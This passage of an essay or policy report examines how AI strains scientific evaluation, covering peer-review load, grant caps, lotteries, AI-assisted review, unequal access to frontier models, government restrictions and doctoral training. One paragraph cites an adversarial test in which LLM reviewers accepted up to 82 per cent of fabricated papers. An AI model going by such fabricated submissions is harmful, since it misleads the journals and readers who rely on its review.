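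Other publishers report similar growth. Achim cites company reports that submissions to Elsevier rose by about 20 per cent in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and those to Springer Nature by more than 30 per cent. In one large submission system, reviewers accepted 43 per cent of invitations in 2018 and 22 per cent in 2024, but invitations more than doubled over the same period, so reviewers agreed to at least as many reviews as before. The share of invitations accepted also began falling well before ChatGPT. In the panel discussion *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), one editor says he now rejects more papers himself to spare reviewers, and admits he may lose strong work this way.

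### Grant proposals that resemble last year's winners

*The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a Northwestern study, compared grant proposals by the same investigators with different amounts of LLM writing. At both the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), proposals with more LLM writing were more similar to projects the agency had funded the year before. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of LLM use was associated with a funding chance about 4 percentage points higher at the NIH, but with no detectable difference at the NSF.

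To test whether LLMs simply make text sound alike, Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021. The rewritten abstracts were about as distinctive as the originals, which suggests that the ideas themselves had converged. Researchers may also use LLMs more for their routine proposals. NIH awards with high LLM use produced about 5 per cent more papers, but not detectably more highly cited ones.

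Funders can't easily detect LLM use by looking for telltale words. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, counted words that LLMs overuse in 221,425 funded abstracts. After ChatGPT's release, these words became 52 per cent more common at the NSF, 27 per cent at the NIH and 54 per cent at UK Research and Innovation. They have since become less common at the NSF and UK Research and Innovation, but are still becoming more common at the NIH. Naser can't tell whether the declines are because researchers are using LLMs less, newer models write differently or authors have learned which words to remove.

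### How authors and reviewers adapt to each other

Cheap papers and hasty reviews can encourage each other. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, model a community in which authors choose between exploratory work and work designed to get accepted. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and quick assessment, which relies on cheap signs of merit and may or may not involve AI. If *x* is the share of authors who aim for acceptance and *y* is the share of quick reviews, then

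author's gain from aiming for acceptance = α + β*y*

reviewer's gain from reviewing quickly = γ + κ*x*

When β and κ are positive, each shortcut makes the other more attractive.

In the paper's illustrative numbers, careful reviewers accept 65 per cent of exploratory papers and 45 per cent of acceptance-oriented ones, while quick reviewers accept 45 and 65 per cent. Acceptance is worth 1 to an author, and effort subtracts 0.2 for exploratory work and 0.1 for acceptance-oriented work. If *y* is the share of reviews that are quick, an author gains −0.1 + 0.4*y* by aiming for acceptance, which is positive when *y* is above a quarter. If *x* is the share of authors aiming for acceptance, a reviewer gains −0.2 + 0.4*x* by reviewing quickly, which is positive when *x* is above a half. A community that starts below both thresholds settles into exploration and careful review, and one that starts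 above both settles into acceptance-oriented work and quick review. In either state, nobody gains by changing alone.

Both communities accept 65 per cent of submissions. But if an exploratory paper is worth 1 to science and an acceptance-oriented one is worth 0.6, the value per submission is 0.65 in the first community and 0.39 in the second, a difference that publication counts don't show. These values are assumed, and if acceptance-oriented papers were worth 1.2, the second community would do better.

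In the model, AI's effect also depends on which work it makes easier. If AI halves the effort of acceptance-oriented work only, authors start switching to it when an eighth of reviews are quick, rather than a quarter. If it halves the effort of both kinds of work, they don't switch until three eighths are quick. If authors can submit two acceptance-oriented papers for every exploratory one, they do better with acceptance-oriented work even when every reviewer is careful.

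To get out of the bad state with these numbers, an institution would have to guarantee careful review for more than 75 per cent of submissions, or pay careful reviewers a bonus of more than a fifth of what acceptance is worth to an author. Either measure can end once enough people have changed their habits. Nobody has measured these thresholds in a real field, but the model gives a good reason to protect careful reviewing before it becomes rare.

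### Caps, fees and lotteries

In the WashU interview *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals*, the editor-in-chief of *Organization Science* argues for redesigning evaluation in science from scratch. Most institutions have so far made smaller changes.

Since September 2025 the NIH has accepted at most six applications a year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. NIH (2025) said that AI tools had enabled some investigators to submit more than 40 in one round. The cap makes researchers choose their best ideas, which they know more about than any panel does. But the NIH says that few investigators exceeded six, so the cap stops extreme cases without reducing the load much, and it doesn't stop a researcher from submitting one bad idea. The agency also refuses applications "substantially developed by AI", a rule that will be hard to enforce if the words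 typical of AI text keep changing. NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) concerns a separate proposal to limit how many research project grants a scientist can hold at once. That would spread money more widely, but it wouldn't help a panel tell good proposals from bad.

Submission fees have a similar effect. In the invented example, any fee between 1 and 1.5 deters weak authors but not strong ones, and Achim finds that fees can work in a two-type version of the model. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest charging more to authors with several papers under review at once, though they have not tried it. Fees could pay reviewers, but they might force poor universities to stop submitting while barely affecting rich laboratories.

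Some funders use lotteries. The Swiss National Science Foundation, for example, can draw lots between proposals that its panel can't separate. This saves the panel from making distinctions it can't make reliably, and removes the reward for final polish. Long odds can also deter weak applicants. In the example, a one-in-three chance of acceptance is worth 0.67, which is more than the strong author's cost of 0.5 but less than the weak author's cost of 1. If AI cuts those costs to 0.1 and 0.2, both enter. A lottery therefore needs a quality threshold and a cap on entries.

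### AI-assisted review and replication

AI can also reduce the effort of checking, an approach that Achim's model supports. Wang and colleagues describe two large trials. At ICLR 2025, the organisers randomly chose reviews to receive AI suggestions. Reviewers revised 5,031 of the 18,946 reviews that received them, and evaluators judged the revised reviews clearer and more informative. In the other trial, the AAAI-26 organisers gave all 22,977 papers in full review an additional AI review, without a score, in under a day. Survey respondents often preferred these reviews to human ones for technical accuracy. Neither result shows that the conferences accepted better papers.

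An all-AI review panel would be a mistake. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0 per cent of their points and pairs of human reviewers in only 3.1 per cent, so a second AI adds much less than a second person. Liu and colleagues cite an adversarial test in which LLM reviewers accepted up to 82 per cent of fabricated papers, some after raising doubts about integrity. They also cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, in which people tended to select the ones they had rated as novel, but GPT-4o didn't.

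AI review works better when it has more than the manuscript. Liu and colleagues also cite an audit of papers produced by automated research systems, in which auditors detected hidden flaws with 53.7 per cent accuracy from the manuscript alone and 81.5 per cent when they also saw files from the research process. A journal that wants help from AI should therefore ask authors for code, data and logs, use the AI to check them, and leave the decision to people. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, which models a journal that builds AI into its workflow, also calls for careful calibration and experiments.

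Replication tests the claim itself. Liu and colleagues propose paying people for successful reproductions, decisive counterexamples and corrections, and using a forecasting market to help identify the claims that most need checking. They haven't tested the scheme as a whole. If random checks were the only deterrent, the penalties would have to be harsh. In the invented example, if one accepted paper in ten faces replication and weak papers always fail, the penalty for failure must be more than 10, five times the value of acceptance, to keep weak authors away. A penalty that large would also ruin some honest researchers who had bad luck. It seems better to replicate the results that other people are about to build on, and to pay for replication separately, because the priority rule gives replicators little credit.

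### Judging people

Achim cites a 2025 study by Galdin and Silbert, which found that generative AI made tailored job applications less informative and left employers less able to identify stronger workers. Research statements and other written applications in science have lost some of their value in the same way.

Counting papers is even riskier. In 2005, a ranking began counting papers in prestigious journals. Gartenberg and colleagues compared 48 business schools that then published more in those journals with 48 similar schools that did not. After ChatGPT's release, annual submissions per school rose by about one paper more in the first group than in the second, and the extra papers were AI-assisted. The measure of incentives is rough, but the result fits the multitask argument that rewarding what is easy to count draws effort away from other work.

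A committee could instead ask each candidate for their three best papers and read them, so a tenth paper wouldn't help. Gartenberg and colleagues recommend reading over counting, but admit that universities worry about fairness and lawsuits. A tired committee may also judge by the journal's name or the candidate's supervisor. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that reviewers may rely more on status as writing becomes less informative, which would strengthen the Matthew effect.

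Funding people instead of projects would greatly reduce the number of proposals. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports selected biomedical scientists for several years and tolerates early failures. In 2011 Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso found that its investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists with NIH grants. Some of the difference may be due to the Institute's skill at picking scientists and not to its funding. Funding people also favours those who already have a record, so a funder would need a separate route for newcomers.

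An oral defence is hard to fake, at least in person. A candidate who let an AI agent choose the statistical test has to explain the choice, and the less she understands the work, the more preparation she needs. But an hour of questions takes up several people's time, so it suits shortlists and large grants better than journal submissions. It also favours confident speakers and brings back some of the language barrier that LLMs lowered. Panels can reduce these problems by sending some questions in advance and scoring the answers against written criteria. An oral defence also can't show whether a result is correct. Alpöge couldn't have explained all of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude, yet Lean had verified it.

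### Where a computer can check the answer

Mathematics comes close to the case in Achim's model where the editor can see quality. In one version of the model, the chance that a review confirms a sound result is

1 − e^(−λ*r*)

where *r* is how deeply the reviewer checks and λ is how quickly checking produces decisive evidence. With λ at 0.5 and *r* at 1, the reviewer confirms 39 per cent of sound results, and would have to go nearly five times as deep to confirm 90 per cent. A proof checker such as Lean makes λ enormous. A mathematics journal could ask for a Lean proof with any AI-generated theorem, and then its referees would only need to check that the formal statement says what the author claims.

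Laboratory fields have a low λ, because checking a result often means repeating the experiment. Referees in these fields mostly judge whether a result is plausible, and LLMs are good at making results look plausible. So these fields have more to gain from requiring time-stamped raw data and paying for replications.

Neither kind of checking shows whether a result matters. If agents sent a journal ten thousand correct theorems, Lean would accept them all, and someone would still have to decide which ones other mathematicians should spend a month on. Scientists judge importance imperfectly, since they preferred probable and familiar ideas in Bao and colleagues' study. Still, mathematics referees can now spend nearly all their time judging importance, while biology referees must also check correctness.

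### Signs that evaluation has stopped working

An evaluation process can keep issuing decisions long after it has stopped picking out good work. A journal, conference or funder could watch for these signs:

- **Acceptance no longer predicts what happens later.** Wang and colleagues report a study of 18,787 ICLR submissions in which the link between acceptance and later citations weakened after ChatGPT's release.
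- **Two panels disagree about the same submissions more often than they used to.** Sending a random sample to a second panel each year would show this.
- **Reviewers miss planted errors.** An editor can add a known flaw to a few test papers, with the authors' consent, and see who finds it.
- **Near-duplicates get through.** Among 3,465 studies of links in a US health survey, one team found 411 that were effectively redundant, according to Wang and colleagues.
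- **Each completed review takes more invitations, and the reviews of a paper increasingly make the same points.**
- **New awards look more and more like last year's.**
- **Decisions change when names and institutions are hidden.** If they change more each year, reviewers are probably replacing the lost signal with reputation.

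## Deciding who gets access to the strongest models

One candidate for a post may have run hundreds of agents on a model that few outsiders can use, while another paid for her own chatbot subscription. A committee that compares their papers is then partly comparing their access to tools. Departments and funders can help, but they need to know whether a researcher lacks the best version of a model, a computing budget, enough agents, private data, laboratory equipment or skill.

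### What access consists of

The strongest models are not on sale. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

Some released models come in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can pay for Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos, and Anthropic decides whether they qualify.

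A Fable subscriber's access depends on her subject. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it passed questions on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. This happened in under 5 per cent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), but the rate could be far higher in a small field. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut its biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August but still barred dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

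Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make up a model, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The best of these models are Chinese and some months behind the strongest American ones.

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word on average, and prices vary widely. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes, a fifth less than Fable 5 cost in June. overfeed.news' *OpenAI and Anthropic issue joint statement on cryptography weaknesses* (2026) lists prices from the marketplace OpenRouter, where OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol Pro costs $2 and $10, and its small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b costs $0.03 and $0.13. Writing a million tokens therefore costs about 300 times as much with Fable 5.2 as with gpt-oss-20b. The cost of solving a problem may differ much less, because a weak model can use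 many tokens without solving it.

The cost rises in proportion to the number of agents. Suppose each agent writes 180,000 tokens an hour, an invented but plausible rate. Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours, roughly the scale of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, would write 158 billion tokens. At Fable's price that would cost $6.3 million, more than nine times the average NIH award for an AI project in 2025, and the tokens they read would cost extra. A hundred agents would cost $63,000 over the same time, which a well-funded laboratory could afford.

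Researchers who train their own models or run open-weight ones also need hardware. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) cites a *Nature* survey in which only 10 per cent of scientists had state-of-the-art hardware, and reports that only 5 per cent of Africa's AI researchers have the computing power that complex AI tasks need. African researchers wait six days for each round of an experiment that takes 30 minutes in the G7 countries, so a rival there could try nearly 300 variations in that time.

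A laboratory can give its agents unpublished data that no competitor has, such as old notebooks. But someone first has to make the data usable, and small institutions often have nobody to do that. Channing and Ghosh describe one project that spent 329.5 hours over six months harmonising nine files from a cancer imaging archive. Agents should make this work faster, though someone who knows how the data were collected will still have to check the result.

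In experimental fields, a researcher may be better off with a mediocre model and her own microscope than with the best model and no lab. Some AI companies now have both strong models and labs. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*, reported the opening of Anthropic's lab in September, and Google DeepMind has a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London.

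Skill is the easiest of these to share. Scientists can now write instructions for a task in a text file for an agent to follow. A laboratory that is good at cleaning noisy data could give its file to everyone else in the field, but it has little reason to under the priority rule.

### How a lead can compound

Cumulative advantage depends on whether this year's lead produces a bigger one next year. In this invented example, one laboratory starts with twice another's resources. At the end of each round, funders and employers hand out new resources according to what the laboratories achieved, and the ratio between the two is raised to a power *k*. After *n* rounds, the ratio is

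2^(*k*ⁿ)

| *k* | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 73 |
| 1.05 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.25 | 1.1 |

The gap grows if *k* is above 1 and closes if it is below 1. Small differences in *k* have large effects after ten rounds. Real laboratories would never reach a ratio of 73, because talented people leave, buildings fill up and funders get nervous, so the table is only a guide to the direction and speed of change.

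We can split *k* into two parts. Suppose that a laboratory's results grow with its resources raised to the power *a*, and that its next budget grows with its results raised to the power *b*. Then

*k* = *a* × *b*

AI mostly affects *a*. If *a* is 0.8, a laboratory with twice the resources gets 1.74 times the results. Whether that gap closes depends on *b*, which committees set. Funding in proportion to results (*b* = 1) would let it close. Favouring winners more strongly (*b* = 1.5) would raise *k* to 1.2 and widen it, even with the same laboratories and tools.

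### Whether AI widens the gap

Nobody has measured *k* for laboratories that use AI, but there is evidence on both sides.

Computing costs may concentrate access in the laboratories with the most money. Google DeepMind expects laboratories to spend more on agents even though each unit of capability is getting cheaper, because agents are taking on longer and harder tasks. When a problem needs a minimum number of agents, a laboratory that can afford only half of them may get no results. But doubling the number of agents probably doesn't double the results, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices and many of their ideas have to wait for laboratory tests.

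AI use is also unequal between countries. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientific use of Gemini is concentrated in certain countries and rises with the size of a country's scientific workforce. This is weaker evidence of a growing gap than it looks, because the same pattern would appear if every scientist used Gemini equally. Use per scientist would be a better measure.

Unequal adoption within a field is more worrying. Yu found that highly cited structural biologists got more out of AlphaFold2 than others did, even though it was free. Free access does little to narrow the gap between researchers if those who know how to use the model already have the best laboratories.

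The same free database also supports the argument that AI can narrow the gaps between researchers. A biologist at a poor university can now look up a protein's predicted structure without paying for an experiment. Cheap models also help with coding and literature searches. Kusumegi and colleagues' preprint data suggest that help with English benefits the least fluent researchers most. Google DeepMind adds that agents could let small teams pursue ambitious ideas and could particularly benefit less wealthy countries, if they become cheap enough. The company sells agents, but its argument is reasonable.

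I expect *k* to be lower where AI supplies something strong laboratories already had, such as a colleague who can edit English or write code, and higher where results keep improving with spending. A model that is six months behind makes little difference to someone polishing a paper, but using one may mean losing a race to prove a theorem.

A funder could estimate *k* from its own records by plotting the logarithm of each laboratory's resources in one grant period against the logarithm in the period before. The slope is a rough estimate of *k*. Luck makes it too low, because a laboratory that had an unusually good year tends to fall back afterwards. It is therefore safer to average several years and compare the slopes before and after agents became common.

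### Developers choose some of the questions

Whoever hands out access also influences what scientists study. Anthropic's programme of free credits for scientists mainly supported biology until August 2026, when *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) opened it to other fields, including ambitious projects that need a lot of computing, like those behind the company's results on the Riemann zeta function and protein design. These are good projects, but they are also ones where a model can make visible progress in weeks. A soil scientist who needs ten years of field measurements has less to offer a company that wants to show what its model can do.

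Developers also choose which problems their own agents work on, as OpenAI did when it assigned a new model to the open Millennium Problems. A company that joins such a race lowers everyone else's chance of being first, which gives other mathematicians a reason to work on something else. That could reduce crowding on famous problems, but it could also drive researchers away from a promising area if they merely suspect that a company is about to enter it.

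### Governments can withdraw a model

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving the models to any foreign national. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States (Kahn, 2026) and, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The legal publication Lawfare described the ban as the first time anyone had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

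About two weeks later the department let approved organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press. It lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, and Bove (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide. Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed under government pressure to release GPT-5.6 first to organisations the government had vetted. The company said it did not want this to become the long-term default, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026).

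Losing a model for less than three weeks probably did most laboratories little harm, but the nationality rule could do much more if it returned. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to check AI users' nationality. If the rule returned, a university laboratory with doctoral students from five countries would have to either deny some of them a tool their colleagues use or stop using it altogether.

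Researchers also can't easily plan for the next withdrawal. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that the administration has not published its framework for examining top models before release, so outsiders don't know which models it covers. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the system "voluntary" in name only. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. A researcher who writes a three-year proposal around next year's model can't assess the risk that it will be blocked or withdrawn.

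### Governments can restrict a subject

In early December 2026, journalists reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and helps protect American ones, had asked AI companies to pause research on cryptography. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the agency that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

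VandeHei could not establish whether all three companies paused. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three had, and one said Anthropic's pause began in October. Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause in their joint statement. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

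The sources also told Reuters that the NSA was considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive work, a first look at any significant finding, and limits on what commercial users could do. It was unclear whether these would be formal requirements.

A good argument for some secrecy is that banks and governments need time to move to newer encryption that doesn't share the weaknesses, and a published method would help attackers in the meantime. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make these decisions. The main argument against a pause is that researchers in other countries won't stop. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made this point, and the two companies repeated it in their statement. Keeping the best tools from outsiders also weakens the evidence that the newer encryption is safe, because cryptographers trust a system when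 many people have tried and failed to break it.

The restrictions also interfere with the priority rule. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. If a university cryptographer finds one of the weaknesses next year, neither she nor a hiring committee will know whether she was first. The companies could deposit dated, sealed descriptions with a third party, which would settle priority later without helping attackers in the meantime.

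A temporary restriction on publishing seems easier to defend than a clearance requirement. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the new encryption in the first half of 2027, which may be a natural time to review the restriction. A clearance requirement has no such end date, and the United States rarely grants clearances to foreigners, who make up much of the field. In the 1990s the American government tried to control the use and export of encryption programs and eventually failed.

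### Five ways to share out access

Most researchers pay for access. They can choose the tool that suits them and switch when a better one appears, and Google DeepMind advises funders to allow this without complicated procurement. But paid access favours those who already have money, which raises *a* for large laboratories. Funders can tell this is happening if AI spending rises much faster than other costs at their best-funded laboratories while researchers elsewhere report doing without these tools.

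Public computing programmes give researchers time on shared machines. In 2024, for example, the United States began a pilot of a National AI Research Resource, which pools computing from federal agencies and companies. A public programme can prioritise neglected questions and let independent researchers test companies' claims. But Channing and Ghosh say that scientists often wait days or weeks for computing time, and that complicated applications favour institutions that already have technical staff. Many public supercomputers were also built for large simulations and cope badly with the millions of small files in AI datasets.

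A bigger problem is that a public machine can't run Claude or GPT-6, because the developers keep the weights. Researchers can use it for open-weight models and their own, but a programme that wants to provide frontier models has to buy access to them. Google DeepMind recommends new public-private partnerships and cites the Genesis Mission, an American government programme that will connect national laboratories with universities and AI companies. As a large customer, the government could negotiate prices, but it may come to depend on one supplier. A programme is failing if most of its users come from institutions that already had plenty of computing power.

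Access grants from AI developers are quick and need little paperwork. In August 2026, Anthropic offered 10,000 scientists a year of Claude, with standard seats free and larger allowances at $15 a month, and said it would extend the scheme. UNESCO counted nearly nine million full-time researchers in 2018, so 10,000 seats would cover about one in 900. Grants also let the company choose which research subjects to support. After a year, a laboratory may have built its methods around a product that it can no longer afford, so a university should ask what access will cost after the free period before it accepts a grant.

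Having researchers apply for access by field, as with Mythos, suits tools that could do serious damage. It lets a vaccine laboratory use the full model without opening it to anonymous users. But the company has to judge who is legitimate, and it can recognise a famous institute more easily than a new group in Nairobi. It also verifies organisations rather than individuals, which leaves out researchers between jobs. Developers could publish how many applications they refuse, by country and type of institution, and let applicants appeal to someone outside the company. If nearly all the approvals go to well-known institutions, the Matthew effect is probably at work.

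Open-weight models are the only option that nobody can switch off, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, treats this as the central problem for regulators, since dangerous users can't be cut off either. The same permanence lets scientists rerun an analysis on exactly the same model five years later, which a company can't promise for its own service. Open models are some months behind the best closed ones, and the largest need expensive hardware, though researchers can pay hosting companies to run them. Governments could also restrict open models. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a ban could be implemented and what it would mean for countries that want control over their own technology.

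These methods work better together. A department could pay for a frontier model and keep an open-weight substitute that can run its most important analyses, testing it once or twice a year. A funder could give every laboratory it supports a modest AI allowance without an application, and award larger sums by competition. If the two laboratories in the example start with 1 and 2 units of resources and each receives 1 more, the ratio between them falls from 2 to 1.5. With *k* at 1.2, the gap after five rounds is then 2.7 to 1 instead of 5.6 to 1. An allowance paid only once slows the divergence, but to stop it the funder would have to bring *k* down to 1, for example by giving less weight to past results when it awards the larger sums.

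## Training and hiring early-career researchers

The head of a laboratory can now spend an AI allowance on agents that search the literature, clean data and debug code, which is much of the work she used to give first-year students. But students learned by doing that work, and it was also what they gave the laboratory in return for being taught.

### What students pay for their training

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms are reluctant to teach skills that workers can take to a rival. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that firms get round this by having juniors do work that earns money while they learn. Similarly, a research supervisor spends hours on a student who may leave for another university, and in return gets several years of cheap, skilled work.

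The student can't easily pay for her training in any other way. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) starts from the fact that much expertise is tacit, meaning nobody can fully write it down. A student learns it by working next to someone who has it. No bank will accept this expertise as collateral, so she can't borrow against what it will earn her later. The training also builds her reputation, through co-authored papers, a well-known laboratory on her CV and a recommendation letter.

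AI now does much of the routine work in research, such as literature searches, standard statistics and first drafts. It doesn't feed cells or align lasers, so a first-year student in a laboratory still has plenty to offer, while one in economics or computational biology has much less.

In this invented example, a doctoral student costs a laboratory 60 a year for five years. Her output is what she adds beyond what the laboratory could get from AI alone.

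| | Output a year, years 1–2 | Output a year, years 3–5 | Surplus if she stays | Surplus if she leaves after year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 40 | 90 | 50 | −40 |
| AI does the early work | 5 | 90 | −20 | −110 |
| AI also raises later output by 20% | 5 | 108 | 34 | −110 |

Later output has to rise by about 7 per cent for the laboratory to break even, and by 26 per cent to bring back the old surplus of 50. If one student in five leaves after two years, the average surplus (last column) falls from 32 without AI to about 5 in the bottom row. A laboratory in that position has good reason to avoid applicants who look risky, such as those from universities it doesn't know.

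### When an apprenticeship still pays

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo ask when a senior person still gains from taking on a trainee. AI raises the amount a trainee must know to be useful, because she has to know more than AI can do alone. It can also increase what a fully trained person produces. Training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI if a fully trained person produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

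A simplified version of the bargain shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a fully trained person produces *X* a year, the interest rate is *r*, and a trainee can leave at any time with whatever she has learned. To keep her working unpaid until year *T*, the senior person teaches her gradually, so that at time *t* she can produce

*X* × e^(−*r*(*T* − *t*))

She then never gains by leaving early. The present value of her work to the senior person is *T* × *X* × e^(−*rT*), where *T* is the length of training and *r* is the interest rate. This is largest when *T* = 1/*r*, and she then starts out producing *X*/*e*. With an interest rate of 20 per cent and *X* = 100, training lasts five years, she starts out producing 37, and the present value of her work is 184.

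If AI alone produces 30, nothing changes. If it produces 50, the senior person has to teach her up to 50 before she is useful, which leaves less training to exchange for her work. Training shrinks to three and a half years and its value to 173. At 80, training lasts about a year and is worth 89. But if AI alone produces 100 and a trained person with AI produces 200, training is worth 347, even though the ratio of the two outputs is only 2. A ratio below *e* is therefore a warning, but it doesn't prove that training is no longer worthwhile.

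Universities don't fit this model closely. Supervisors rarely ration what they teach, and students receive a stipend and stay partly because they want the degree. A department could still usefully estimate how a trained researcher using AI compares with AI alone in its field. Rayo says in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that universities could help by teaching general principles, so that graduates start above the floor.

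### Who learns from whom

A field can also lose expertise without losing any students. In Ide's model, each supervisor needs a fixed number of students, and each student ends up exactly as skilled as her supervisor. Suppose that 100 students start each year and each supervisor takes five, so the best twenty supervisors train everyone. If AI takes over some tasks and each supervisor needs only four, the best twenty train eighty students, and the other twenty students go to supervisors ranked 21 to 25. Those students learn less and later become weaker supervisors.

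If skill follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few people are far better than the rest, Ide's assumptions imply that skill grows in each generation by a factor of

*n*^(1/α)

where *n* is the number of novices per expert and α is larger when exceptional people are rarer. With α = 3, cutting *n* from five to four lowers growth from 71 to 59 per cent a generation. Real students aren't copies of their supervisors, so the direction matters more than the figures.

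AI could have the opposite effect if it saves so much supervision time that the best people run more projects and take more students in total. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better. A fellowship that follows the student would help because she could bring money to a leading laboratory that no longer needs her routine work. In the example above, a fellowship of 4 a year would cover the laboratory's loss of 20.

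### The pre-doctoral market

In economics, many people now spend a year or two as full-time research assistants before they apply for a doctorate. They often accept pay well below what they could earn in finance or technology, hoping for a strong recommendation letter. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) models this market as a game between supervisors, assistants and admissions committees.

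An assistant knows her own ability, but the supervisor and the committees don't, and nobody can see how hard she works. Her payoff is

*w* − *c* + β × *P* × *V*

where *w* is her wage, *c* the cost of her effort, *P* her chance of a doctoral place, *V* what the place is worth and β how much she values the future. The supervisor's reputation keeps the letters honest, because committees stop believing someone who praises weak assistants. The letters are informative as long as strong letters are worth the effort only to able assistants.

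In a hypothetical example, there are 100 places, each worth 30 units to an assistant today, and only people with a strong letter get in. Without AI, earning a strong letter takes 6 units of effort for an able assistant and 18 for a weaker one. The 200 able assistants earn letters and half of them get places, so a letter is worth 15 and the weaker assistants don't try. AI then reduces the effort to 5 and 9. Now 100 weaker assistants earn strong letters too, so the chance of a place falls to a third and a letter is worth 10. An able assistant's net gain falls from 9 to 5, even though AI has made her work easier, while a weaker assistant's rises from 0 to 1.

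Wang calls the underlying problem "effort laundering", where a research assistant hands in polished code or a tidy literature review that took her little thought. AI helps assistants more when it mainly makes able people better at the original parts of research, because supervisors who want a few excellent papers will then compete for those people. It hurts assistants when it mainly replaces routine work, especially if their supervisors want as many papers as possible. Wang expects the market to split between assistants who learn to have ideas, which top departments reward, and assistants who learn to manage AI workflows.

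Much of this follows from Wang's assumptions, including that the number of places is fixed and that AI can't do the original work by itself. The second assumption was a reasonable simplification in 2025, but AI now proposes hypotheses and finds proofs, so a clever idea in a research assistant's notes may not be hers either. Recommendation letters will have to depend more on what the supervisor has seen her do. Wang suggests testing the model, for example by checking whether letters now praise coding less often and original questions more often.

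### Why there were fewer places in 2026

Universities in the United States are offering fewer doctoral places. Miller and Smith, in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations*, report that 55 members of the Association of American Universities, a group of leading research universities, accepted 15 per cent fewer doctoral applicants for autumn 2026 than for the previous year. These figures count offers, not enrolled students, as the University of Arizona notes in *U of A grows doctoral admissions, talent*. Arizona's own offers rose by 1 per cent.

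*Federal Funding and Visa Uncertainty Shape Fall 2026 Graduate Admissions* (Mulvey and Owens, 2026) found that first-year graduate enrolment in physics and astronomy fell by 8 per cent in autumn 2025, the largest fall since 1994 outside the pandemic. Domestic enrolment fell by 5 per cent and international enrolment by 11 per cent.

Most of this is due to money and immigration policy. Federal agencies have cancelled grants and slowed new ones, and some universities now let departments admit only the students they can already fund. International applications to the 55 universities fell by 21 per cent. In 2026 the government replaced open-ended student visas with a fixed four-year term, although most doctorates take five or six years. According to the Council of Graduate Schools' *2026 International Flash Survey Brief* (2026), 78 per cent of institutions expect fewer international applications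 as a result.

AI was not among the main themes in physics chairs' comments. Domestic applications to the 55 universities rose by 3 per cent, so fear of AI does not appear to be deterring American students. The cuts also reach subjects where AI agents do little of the research. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education (2026) reports, for example, that Temple University has paused nine doctoral programmes in its College of Liberal Arts, including the one in African American studies.

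AI may still have a small effect that these figures can't show. A supervisor with an uncertain grant may find it easier to do without a student if AI agents can clean her data. To find out, a funder could compare offers to domestic students in computational and bench-based fields that depend on the same agency. If AI has had an effect, offers should have fallen further in the computational fields.

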